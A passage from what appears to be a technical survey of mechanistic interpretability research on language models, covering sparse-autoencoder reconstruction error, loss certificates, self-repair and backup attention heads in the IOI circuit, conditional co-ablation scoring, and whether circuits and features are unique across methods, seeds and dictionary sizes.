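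Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, found a real case where the two measures disagree. Much of a layer's activation is left over from earlier layers, so SAEs trained separately at each layer learn the same information repeatedly. Poduval and colleagues fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from one selected layer to the next. They trained the later SAE only on what the map could not predict. To reconstruct the later activation, they applied the map to the earlier reconstruction and added the later SAE's output.

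In Pythia-1.4B, these residualized SAEs reconstructed 78.0% to 86.4% of the variance, depending on how many features could be active, compared with 82.3% to 90.2% for ordinary SAEs. But the residualized SAEs preserved the model's predictions better when the researchers replaced the activations at four layers with reconstructions computed from clean activations. With 320 active features per layer, the prediction loss was 2.398, close to the unmodified model's 2.260.

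The advantage of residualized SAEs was less consistent when each replacement affected the input to the next. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active features, and residualized ones did better with 160 or 320. In Gemma 2 9B, residualized SAEs roughly halved the increase in loss. Depending on the spacing between layers, the increase was 1.591 to 2.371 with ordinary SAEs and 0.743 to 1.093 with residualized ones.

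Part of this improvement may come from the linear maps, which are neither sparse nor easy to interpret. The reconstruction at a later layer also uses features from all the earlier selected layers, so it can use more features in total than an ordinary SAE at that layer. Residualized SAEs were usually worse at a task where researchers ablate features to remove an unwanted signal while keeping a useful one. Even so, the results show that one SAE can reconstruct less variance than another yet preserve predictions better.

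*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for copying, subject-verb agreement and indirect object identification. It compares six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B. The researchers predicted the combined effect of several features on each behavior and checked how often the prediction had the wrong sign. The rank correlation between unexplained variance and these errors was between −0.11 and −0.01. A measure of how well the features' separate effects explain their combined effect correlated more strongly with the errors, at 0.27 to 0.43.

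Even a reconstruction error of zero wouldn't show that the features are the right ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many SAEs can perfectly reconstruct activations that lie along a single direction $v$. One such SAE uses two features that point mostly away from $v$, in opposite directions, so that their sideways parts cancel:

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta \, v \pm \sin\theta \, u ,$$

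where $u$ is at right angles to $v$. If $\theta$ is 80°, removing one feature produces a squared error about eight times as large as removing both, because nothing cancels the other feature's sideways part. An ablation could therefore make a feature look very important because of how the SAE divided up the activation.

### A guarantee about average loss

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) ask whether an SAE preserves enough of a model's predictions to guarantee something about the original model. They use the SAE's reconstruction to derive a certificate, which is an upper limit on the model's average loss.

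Let $R(M)$ be the average loss of the model $M$ over all text of some kind, in bits per token. To keep the loss within a fixed range, they mix the model's predictions with uniform guessing. No two models can then differ by more than $\Delta$ on any input. With equal parts of each and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

$$\Delta = \log_2(1 + V) .$$

This is about 16.97 bits for Llama 3 8B.

Let $S$ be the same model with one layer's activations replaced by their reconstructions. On any input $z$, the original loss can exceed the new loss by no more than the difference between them:

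$$\ell(M; z) \le \ell(S; z) + \left| \ell(M; z) - \ell(S; z) \right| .$$

Averaging over inputs gives $R(M) \le R(S) + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the average size of that difference, or loss gap.

The next step limits which features the SAE may use. The researchers run it on a separate set of texts and collect every feature that becomes active. Let $P$ be the model that can use only this pool of features, and let $\eta$ be the probability that a new input needs a feature outside the pool. When the pool contains everything needed, $P$ and $S$ are identical. Otherwise their losses differ by at most $\Delta$. Therefore $R(S) \le R(P) + \Delta\eta$, and combining the two steps gives

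$$R(M) \le R(P) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta .$$

For layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, the measured values give

$$6.206 + 0.915 + 16.97 \times 0.0029 \approx 7.17 \text{ bits}.$$

Allowing for the limited sample of 10,000 sequences raises this to 7.92. Both are far below 16.97, the loss from guessing uniformly, so the certificate is meaningful. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the limit is between 17.05 and 26.29 bits even with unlimited data, so no certificate is possible there. The SAEs at later layers had smaller errors, and the rest of the model amplified those errors less. In GPT-2 small, the layers differed much less. The researchers also limited every SAE to 64 active features, regardless of the rule it was trained with, which may have hurt some of them.

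A model with reconstructed activations can pass this test and still behave very differently from the original. At layer 30, the two models had the same most likely next token only 67% of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that measuring the original model directly gives a tighter limit, about 5.50 bits. They use the indirect method because it succeeds only if the SAE preserves enough information. They also say that the certificate doesn't cover the meaning or causal role of individual features.

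An average can hide the loss of a rare behavior. Suppose a behavior affects one token in 10,000 and the SAE destroys it. Even if the loss on each of those tokens changes by the maximum of 16.97 bits, the average loss gap rises by only 0.0017 bits. The certificate would barely change, whether the behavior was a rare spelling or a refusal to help with a weapon.

### Swapping the errors between prompts

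Researchers could test whether the error carries a particular behavior by exchanging it between two prompts. Take "The teacher" and "The teachers", and record the features and the error for both at one layer. Let $m(i, j)$ be the model's preference for the singular verb when it runs with the features from prompt $i$ and the error from prompt $j$. The share of the behavior that moves with the error is

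$$\frac{m(1,1) - m(1,2)}{m(1,1) - m(2,2)} .$$

If the preference is 3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second, and swapping only the errors lowers it from 3 to 1.8, the errors' share of the difference is $1.2/6 = 0.2$. Marks and colleagues calculated indirect effects, which estimate this for one error node at a time. A fuller test would swap the errors at every position in the sentence together, and repeat the swap at each layer.

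The test needs a control, because combining features and errors from different prompts may itself lower the preference. Researchers could use the error from a third prompt with a different singular subject, such as "The doctor". If this also lowered the preference to 1.8, the mismatch would explain the drop, and the test would give no evidence that the error carried the subject's number. If the preference stayed near 3, the original drop would be good evidence that the error carried the number.

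If the reconstruction error's share of the behavior was near zero at every layer, on a wide range of prompts, that would support the claim that the features carry the behavior. If the share was substantial but shrank toward zero with larger dictionaries, the missing part would probably be features that the smaller dictionaries had not learned. If the share stayed the same, more features of this kind would not complete the explanation, and researchers would have a strong reason to look at the neurons instead. The most informative prompts would be unusual ones like the scrambled malware request, where the model refused and the features explained almost nothing.

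## How backup mechanisms and redundancy hide part of a behavior

Even a circuit with no reconstruction error can leave out part of a behavior, because when one part of a model is ablated, other parts that did little before may compensate. Researchers can then underestimate both the ablated part, because the backup makes up for its loss, and the backup, because it does little while the first part is working.

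Both mistakes are easy to make on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed groups of attention heads and measured how far the logit difference, or margin, fell from its value of 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads removed | Sum of the effects of removing each head alone | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
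| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would predict. For random groups of heads, the two figures were about the same. The order of removal also affects which heads seem to matter. Removing the name movers first lowered the margin by 0.28, and then removing the backups lowered it by another 1.02. In the reverse order, removing the backups lowered it by 0.30 and removing the name movers by another 1.00. Even with all 11 heads gone, about half of the correct name's margin was left, so other parts of the model must also contribute to it.

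### How researchers found self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups in 2022 while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out all three and, to their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. (Gong and colleagues' figure of 0.28 is 11% of the margin, but Gong and colleagues used different sentences and replaced the heads' outputs with zeros instead of averages.) Wang and colleagues then repeated their search on the damaged model and picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the output.

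Only four of these heads behaved much like name movers in the intact model. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended more to the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. They may do other things on other kinds of text and be backups only for this task. Wang and colleagues thought that training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that redundancy was more likely to appear when researchers studied a narrow part of a model's behavior.

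They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors models that can cope with damage. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation even in models trained without dropout and called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

Backup heads are only one source of self-repair. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda described two others. One is normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model uses it. If removing a head shrinks the stream from size 5 to size 4, another head's contribution of 1 goes from a fifth of the stream to a quarter. Its influence grows by 25%, although the head has not changed. The other source is anti-erasure. Later parts of the model normally cancel some of a head's output, and when researchers remove the head, these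 parts cancel less, which makes up for some of the loss.

Gong and colleagues measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the IOI margin:

| Heads | Intact model | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups' contribution rose by 1.11, and the combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17. So the known backup name movers account for only about half of the self-repair. Some of the rest probably came from the heads that normally lower the correct name's score, but these totals don't show which heads changed.

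### Scoring a part before and after the damage

Gong and colleagues' method looks for parts whose importance grows after an ablation. The researcher first supplies a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers. For every other part $u$, the method measures the effect of removing $u$ from the intact model and from the model without $S$:

$$\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}} ,$$

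where $z_0$ is the list of logits from the intact model and the other subscripts show which parts are missing. The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u) .$$

To measure the size of a change $v$ in the logits, they take its variance over the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities $p_i$, and average over prompts:

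$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2, \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_i p_i v_i .$$

A change that adds the same amount to every logit has a size of zero, which makes sense because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2. If removing a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.1, the size of the effect is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0016$. If removing the same head after the name movers are gone lowers that logit by 1, the size of the effect is 0.16. The head's score is the difference, about 0.158. A head that has the same effect in both cases scores zero, even if it is important.

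A score that considers one part of the intact model at a time cannot always find a backup, and Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary set is working and 0 when it is gone. A backup has activation $b = 1$ and an irrelevant part has activation $n = 1$. The output depends on

$$q + (1 - q)\, b .$$

In the intact model $q = 1$, so this expression equals 1 whatever $b$ is. Removing the backup changes nothing, and the derivative with respect to $b$ is $1 - q = 0$. The same is true of the irrelevant part, $n$, which does not appear in the expression. The two parts have the same activation, derivative and ablation effect, so any score calculated from only those three values is the same for both. When the primary set is removed, $q = 0$ and the expression equals $b$. Removing the backup then lowers it from 1 to 0, while removing the irrelevant part still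 changes nothing.

The proof applies to single ablations and to attribution patching, but not to every measurement of an intact model. On the IOI task, a score based on how closely the size of a head's output correlates with the size of the name movers' outputs did almost as well as the new method. Attention to the correct name did even better, but a researcher would think to check it only if they already knew what name movers do. The backups are also partly active in the intact model, where they contribute 0.57 to the margin.

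Conditional scoring also saves a lot of computation. A candidate head can interact with any one of the three name movers, any two of them, or all three, which gives seven possible interactions. The difference $\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u$ is exactly the sum of all seven, so two runs per candidate are enough to measure their combined effect, but not how much each interaction contributed.

### What conditional scoring found

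Gong and colleagues used the method to rank the 141 heads in GPT-2 small that are not name movers. It ranked the known backups above the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method that used only the intact model and 0.758 for ranking heads by their effect in the damaged model alone.

The ranking also depended on removing the right heads. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones that matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When they removed each of 16 matching sets instead of the name movers, the average AUC was 0.40, worse than chance. To test whether normalization could explain the result, they froze its scale at the values from the intact model. The AUC rose to 0.983, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

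Although the AUC was 0.941, only four of the eight backup heads ranked in the top eight of the 141 heads. Comparing the intact and damaged models matters more than the exact measure used. Taking the same before-and-after difference with a gradient method gave an AUC of 0.938, and dividing the two effect sizes instead of subtracting them gave 0.984.

The top-ranked heads take part in the repair. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then froze the top eight heads at their original outputs, so these heads could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the eight known backups and 0.27 when they froze random heads.

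They next tested whether adding these heads makes the circuit more complete. Their incompleteness score compares how much the margin falls in the full model with how much it falls in the circuit when the name movers are removed from both. Adding the top eight heads lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads left it about the same. The circuit that Wang and colleagues documented scored 0.30.

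But the heads with the largest effects in the damaged model lowered the score further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a known backup. A circuit can therefore respond to damage in nearly the right way without containing the right parts. Gong and colleagues prefer their own selection because removing it along with the name movers affects the model more like removing the known backups does. The match is still loose, since the two margins differed by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads, and the intact margin is only 2.57.

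Researchers have labeled backup heads only in GPT-2 small, so tests on other models have to be less direct. Gong and colleagues studied eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, using repeated sequences of random tokens. They removed the four heads most responsible for continuing the repetition, plus ten others chosen by each method. Removing the ten heads chosen by conditional scoring did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing random heads.

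This is weak evidence that the other models have dormant backups, because removing heads that were important all along would also do a lot of damage. A gradient method that used only the intact model did slightly better on average, at 6.86 times the damage of random heads compared with 6.70. In twelve further tests with different primary heads and sentence forms, the conditional scores correlated positively with measured repair eleven times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

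### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies redundancy by how a part combines its inputs. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate adds them up.

The type of gate determines which experiment can find its inputs. In noising, researchers start with a normal run and replace one activation with its value from a corrupted input. In denoising, they start with the corrupted run and restore one normal activation. Chen and colleagues built a tiny model of each gate with two inputs, $A_1$ and $A_2$:

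| Gate | Output with both inputs | Fall when only $A_1$ is removed | Rise when only $A_1$ is restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER, with inputs of 1 and 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

Noising finds every input of an AND or ADDER gate, and denoising finds every input of an OR or ADDER gate. Most circuit searches use noising, so they tend to miss part of each OR gate. A search that discards parts one at a time drops one input of an OR gate, since removing it doesn't change the output, and then keeps the other because it now looks essential. A gradient method that scores each input while the other is present may keep neither.

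A faithful circuit therefore needs only one input from each OR gate, but to end the behavior, researchers have to remove all of that gate's inputs. By contrast, removing any one input disables an AND gate. Refusal in Mistral Small and Qwen3-4B may resemble an AND gate, because Siu and colleagues seem to have ended some refusals by intervening on either of two groups of components.

Chen and colleagues propose searching with both noising and denoising and comparing the results. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. On IOI in GPT-2 small, removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect, as expected. Removing a circuit found with both searches did more damage than removing one of the same size found with noising alone. The OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function, as expected if the heads are interchangeable,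 while the AND gates usually combined heads with different functions.

The results don't show how common OR gates are, because the proportions depend heavily on the search method. A search that removed connections one by one found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. Two methods that favor connections with large individual effects found far fewer OR connections, and one of these also found few AND connections. The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections.

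Denoising can also miss a backup because it restores the activation from the intact model, where the backup may have been doing very little. The IOI backups add 0.57 to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers are removed, so restoring their intact outputs would supply only about a third of what they can contribute.

### A search that found no backup

Some behaviors may have no backup. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models predict whether a sentence will continue with a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" suggests a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" suggests a thing, such as a storm. They scored each model by taking the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people and subtracting the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things.

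Four models each had a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85: GPT-2 small and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Qwen's circuit had 1.74% of the model's connections, and the others had 7% to 13%. Removing just the 20 highest-ranked connections lowered faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06. No other set of 20 tested brought it below 0.58.

They then removed the whole circuit and ran the same search on what was left. In every model, the best circuit of any size had a faithfulness of 0.0004 or less. When they removed only the top 20 connections and searched again, the best faithfulness was between 0.016 and 0.056. If these models had a backup like the one for IOI, one might have expected this last search to find it, because most of the original circuit was still in place.

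Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup could still exist. Finding it might take a different measure of success, different sentences or a much larger set of connections.

The search would also miss a backup that shares an early step with the main route. The connection from the input to the first MLP was among the most important in the animacy circuits, and if a backup also depended on it, cutting it would disable both routes. The IOI backups would probably also disappear if researchers removed the heads that signal which name to avoid. These results are therefore good evidence against a compact backup that shares no steps with the main route, but weaker evidence against one that replaces only a later step, as the IOI backups do.

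### Three kinds of redundancy

Researchers use "redundancy" for several situations. A dormant backup does little until another part fails. Parallel active routes each send enough signal all the time, as in the earlier toy model with a capped output. A signal can also be spread over many parts that each add a small amount.

| Kind of redundancy | What the other parts do when researchers remove one | Test that detects it |
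|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | One or more of them contribute much more than before | Measure each part's effect with and without the main part |
| Parallel active routes | They keep sending the same signal, which is still enough | Restore one route at a time in a corrupted run |
| Signal spread over many parts | They keep contributing the same small amounts | Remove larger and larger groups and check whether the losses add up |

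As in the toy model, ablation alone can't distinguish a dormant backup from a parallel active route, so researchers also have to record what the second part contributes. The IOI backups fall between these two cases, because they are active in the intact model but their output grows gradually as researchers reduce the name movers' output.

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, provide some evidence that signals are spread over many parts of a model. They studied how ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters predict the next token in Wikipedia text. Starting from the output, they added the connections that carried the largest vectors and checked how closely these connections reproduced the full model's predictions.

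About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely token. About 1% recovered 40% to 60% of the total probability, but recovering much more took roughly ten times as many connections. The researchers think the rest of the prediction comes from many fairly independent paths, mostly in later layers. A circuit chosen because it recovers the most likely token could therefore miss most of the connections that determine how likely the other tokens are.

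Kervadec and colleagues ranked connections by the size of the vectors they carried, not by their effect on the output. Removing less than 0.01% of all connections barely changed the predictions, even though some of those removed had seemed among the most important. This result doesn't show whether other parts of the model compensated or the connections mattered less than their size suggested. The study also looked at predictions in general, so a particular behavior such as refusal might be much more concentrated.

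### How common backups are for safety-relevant behaviors

Before relying on negative results like the one for animacy, researchers should check that the search can find a backup when one exists. GPT-2 small was one of the four models in that study, and its IOI backups are known. Researchers could remove the name movers and see whether the same search finds the backups. They could then also remove earlier heads to see how much of the shared route must remain for the search to succeed.

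To estimate how common backups are, researchers would need to test many behaviors, such as refusal, sycophancy and evaluation awareness, in several models. For each behavior, they would remove the main set of parts and measure the loss twice. In one run, the remaining parts would respond normally, which gives the loss $L_{\text{free}}$. In the other, all of those parts and the normalization factors would stay frozen at their intact values, which gives $L_{\text{frozen}}$. The share of the loss that the model repairs is

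$$\frac{L_{\text{frozen}} - L_{\text{free}}}{L_{\text{frozen}}} .$$

For the IOI name movers, $L_{\text{free}}$ is 0.28 and $L_{\text{frozen}}$ should be close to their direct contribution of 2.52, so the model repairs about 89% of the loss. Repeating the calculation with only the normalization factors frozen would show how much of the repair comes from rescaling.

If the model repaired a substantial share of the damage, researchers could use conditional scoring to find the parts responsible. They would remove the highest-scoring parts together with the main set and compare the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size. They would also check that the model could still do unrelated tasks, since it might stop misbehaving only because it could no longer write a sensible answer.

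Full replies would make the frozen runs harder to interpret, because after a few words the damaged model's text may differ so much from the intact model's that the frozen activations no longer fit it. Researchers could calculate the repair share on the first token of the reply or on a fixed reply, and separately let the damaged model write freely to see whether the behavior comes back. They would also need varied prompts, because a backup might matter only for requests in another script or with a particular system prompt.

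Gong and colleagues scored all 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B on 48 prompts in about six minutes on a single GPU. Testing each of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons the same way would take hundreds of times longer. Researchers would probably start with the gradient version, which did almost as well on IOI, and then confirm the most promising candidates by ablation.

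## Whether the parts found are unique and specific to the behavior

Most searches for a circuit return a single set of parts, which researchers often call "the" circuit for a behavior. Another search might find a different set that works equally well, so the first set may be only one of the places where the model can produce the behavior. The parts might also be ones the model needs for nearly everything it does. Removing them would end the behavior along with many others, so the removal would give little evidence about how the model does this task in particular.

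### Ablating another task's circuit

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks by ablating one task's circuit and measuring the damage to performance on another task. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and the easy and hard parts of a science exam. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with about 3 to 4 billion parameters.

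Every part of the model was scored on each of 1,000 examples per task, and the top 10% were kept for each example. A task's circuit is the set of parts in the top 10% on at least half of its examples. Reuse is the share of an example's top parts that belong to the circuit, averaged over the examples. If an example has 24 top parts and 21 are in the circuit, its share is 21/24, or 88%.

The researchers then set the circuit's parts to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. As a control, they did the same to a random set of parts from outside the circuit, matched in size and types of parts. Their specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit, minus the average it loses without each of the other five tasks' circuits. If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 59 without each of the others, the gap is 1 point.

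They scored parts with attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and with RelP, the relevance-propagation method:

| Parts | Scoring method | Median reuse | Extra accuracy lost compared with the control, as a share of intact accuracy | Specificity gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
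| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were much the same from one example to the next, but when EAP-IG was used to find them, ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task hardly more than ablating another task's circuit did. Neuron circuits were far more specific to their task, but very few of the neurons that mattered on one example also mattered on most others.

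The size of the parts explains some of the low specificity. An MLP block is a layer's entire MLP, and Llama 3.2 3B has only 28 of them. Its EAP-IG circuit for addition contained all 28, and the one in Gemma 2 2B contained about 24 of 26. A model could do few tasks with that many blocks disabled, so the gap would be small even if the model handled each task quite differently inside them. There were also too few MLP blocks outside these circuits to build a properly matched control.

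Li and Subramani also ablated only the parts that one task's circuit had and another's lacked. For most tasks, this hurt the other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception. It lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25% on average. So at least one task depends on some large parts much more than the other tasks do.

Few neurons recurred across examples, but the top 10% is more than 20,000 neurons per example, and many of them may hardly affect the answer. Ablating the few that recurred still seriously damaged performance on most tasks. Neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except those for the two parts of the science exam, as one would expect if each circuit were specific to its task.

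Neurons can affect a behavior more than random neurons do without being specific to it. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied how Qwen3-0.6B chooses between two capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions changed nothing, because those values were nearly the same on every question. The neurons supported answering in general but showed no sign of encoding the particular city. Li and Subramani guarded against a similar mistake by repeating their tests with mean ablation, which gave gaps of 1.6 points for heads and MLP blocks and 36.1 for neurons under EAP-IG.

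### A first look at SAE features

In an appendix, Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for heads and MLP blocks. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, close to the 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits contained an average of 226 features, while neuron circuits contained an average of 2,242 neurons.

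These results are preliminary because they come from one model and one family of SAEs. The researchers also left the reconstruction error in place, and at one layer it accounted for 53% of the variance. They tested larger dictionaries on only three tasks, and reuse changed little in those.

The result most relevant to location comes from IOI, where removing the 256 features that recurred across sentences left accuracy at 100%. Removing each sentence's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by at least 12, making that name more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. If so, finding the relevant features for each sentence may not yield one small set for the whole task.

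### Two scoring methods, two circuits

EAP-IG and RelP often found different parts for the same task. Their circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. For two circuits of 50 parts each, these overlaps mean about 19 and 36 shared parts.

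This comparison makes the disagreement look more important than it is. EAP-IG selects so many of the MLP blocks that its circuits for different tasks are bound to overlap. The RelP circuits were also worse than the EAP-IG circuits, since ablating the RelP circuits did only slightly more damage than ablating the control.

The neuron circuits are better evidence that a task has no unique circuit. The two methods found neuron circuits that overlapped by only 0.16 but did about equally well on necessity and specificity. These circuits could still be different stages of one computation, in which case removing either would break it. To show that they are alternatives, researchers would have to test whether each circuit can do the task with the other removed.

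The methods may disagree partly because they estimate different things. In this study, EAP-IG estimated the effect of putting corrupted activations into a normal run, while RelP estimated the effect of restoring normal activations to a corrupted one. Chen and colleagues showed, using logic gates, that these two experiments can reveal different parts of the same mechanism. RelP also ignores a part's effect on where later heads attend.

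### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a tiny network, researchers can check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. On average, each circuit had about 536 possible labelings of its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations.

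They also worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms and looking for each in the network. They found 159 places where one or the other matched the network perfectly under activation swaps. As layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on more tasks reduced the number, up to about four tasks, so models that do many things may allow fewer alternatives.

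Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and the same way of simplifying the network. This rule is meant to exclude explanations that differ only in their level of detail, but some still count as incompatible. In one circuit, a neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1 and lowest when both are 1. The neuron is a NAND gate (off only when both inputs are 1) if the cutoff between "off" and "on" is low, and a NOR gate (on only when both are 0) if the cutoff is high. Both labels roughly describe a neuron that tracks how many inputs are 1. Some other labelings differ only in what a gate would do on a combination of values that can never occur.

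The 85 circuits are harder to reconcile because they contain different parts. Some are probably larger versions of others, since adding a harmless neuron to a working circuit gives another working circuit. The networks they were found in are also far simpler than a language model, but the paper argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why it would.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behavior, which is a theoretical reason to expect alternative circuits in language models. There are so many possible circuits that some must produce nearly the same output by coincidence. Suppose five parts add 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the score of the right answer. The sets {5}, {1, 4} and {2, 3} share no parts, but each adds exactly 5. If the right answer only has to beat the others by some margin,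 near matches work too. The proof doesn't show that the model relies on each of these circuits separately.

Yavuz found alternative sets of neurons in real language models by testing all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Copying in the 12 activations from the question about the hero usually made the model prefer "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group had this effect, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce it alone.

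These subsets may not be separate mechanisms, because the neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for "Scar" by 0.5. If the preference starts at 2, any five neurons can reverse it, so two separate sets of five will work. If it starts at 4, reversing it takes nine, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The data fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the preference was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz treats this as exploratory because the cutoff of 4 was chosen after seeing some of the results.

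### Features that change with the seed and the dictionary size

Looking for a circuit in SAE features adds another choice, because researchers must first train a dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to initialize their weights. They matched features between the two dictionaries as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity between the features' directions was at least 0.7.

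Only 42% of features were shared between training runs in Pythia 160M, and only 30% in a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B. Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features had readable meanings, so a readable meaning does not guarantee that another training run will find the same feature. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. An older type of SAE was more consistent across runs.

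Unsuitable training text doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistency. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on text that each model had generated, and the features were generally no more consistent than those from SAEs trained on ordinary web text. About half of the features were shared in GPT-2, but only about a tenth in Llama 3.1 8B.

Dictionary size also affects which features a sparse autoencoder learns. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a small dictionary with three features for colors and three for shapes. A larger dictionary might have nine features, one for each combination, because it can then describe a blue square with one active feature instead of two. This affects how specific an ablation is. Ablating "blue" changes how the model represents every blue object,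 while ablating "blue square" doesn't affect blue circles.

### Different sets, one mechanism

Someone who thinks the behavior has a location can reply that sets with different parts may describe the same mechanism, just as "blue" plus "square" and "blue square" describe the same object. Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors, for example, looked different but acted through largely the same circuit.

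Leask and colleagues found that SAE dictionaries of different sizes differ in content as well as in detail. When they broke down the features of a large dictionary with another SAE, a feature for Albert Einstein split into science, famous people, German and a few others, including words that start with a capital E. Those pieces resembled the features of smaller dictionaries. But in a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in one of 768, and adding such features to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions because they carried information it had missed.

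SAEs trained from different seeds find only some of the same features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About half of the features reappeared in nearly every run, and about a tenth in almost none. The features that reappeared mattered much more to the model's predictions. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in each run, which suggests that each SAE divides a shared region differently. But that region has an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space, so finding it each time does little to narrow down a location.

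In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest support for the reply. They studied a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. They used five sets of tokens, four from frequency bands ranging from rare to common and one mixed. They ran the same search three times for each set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

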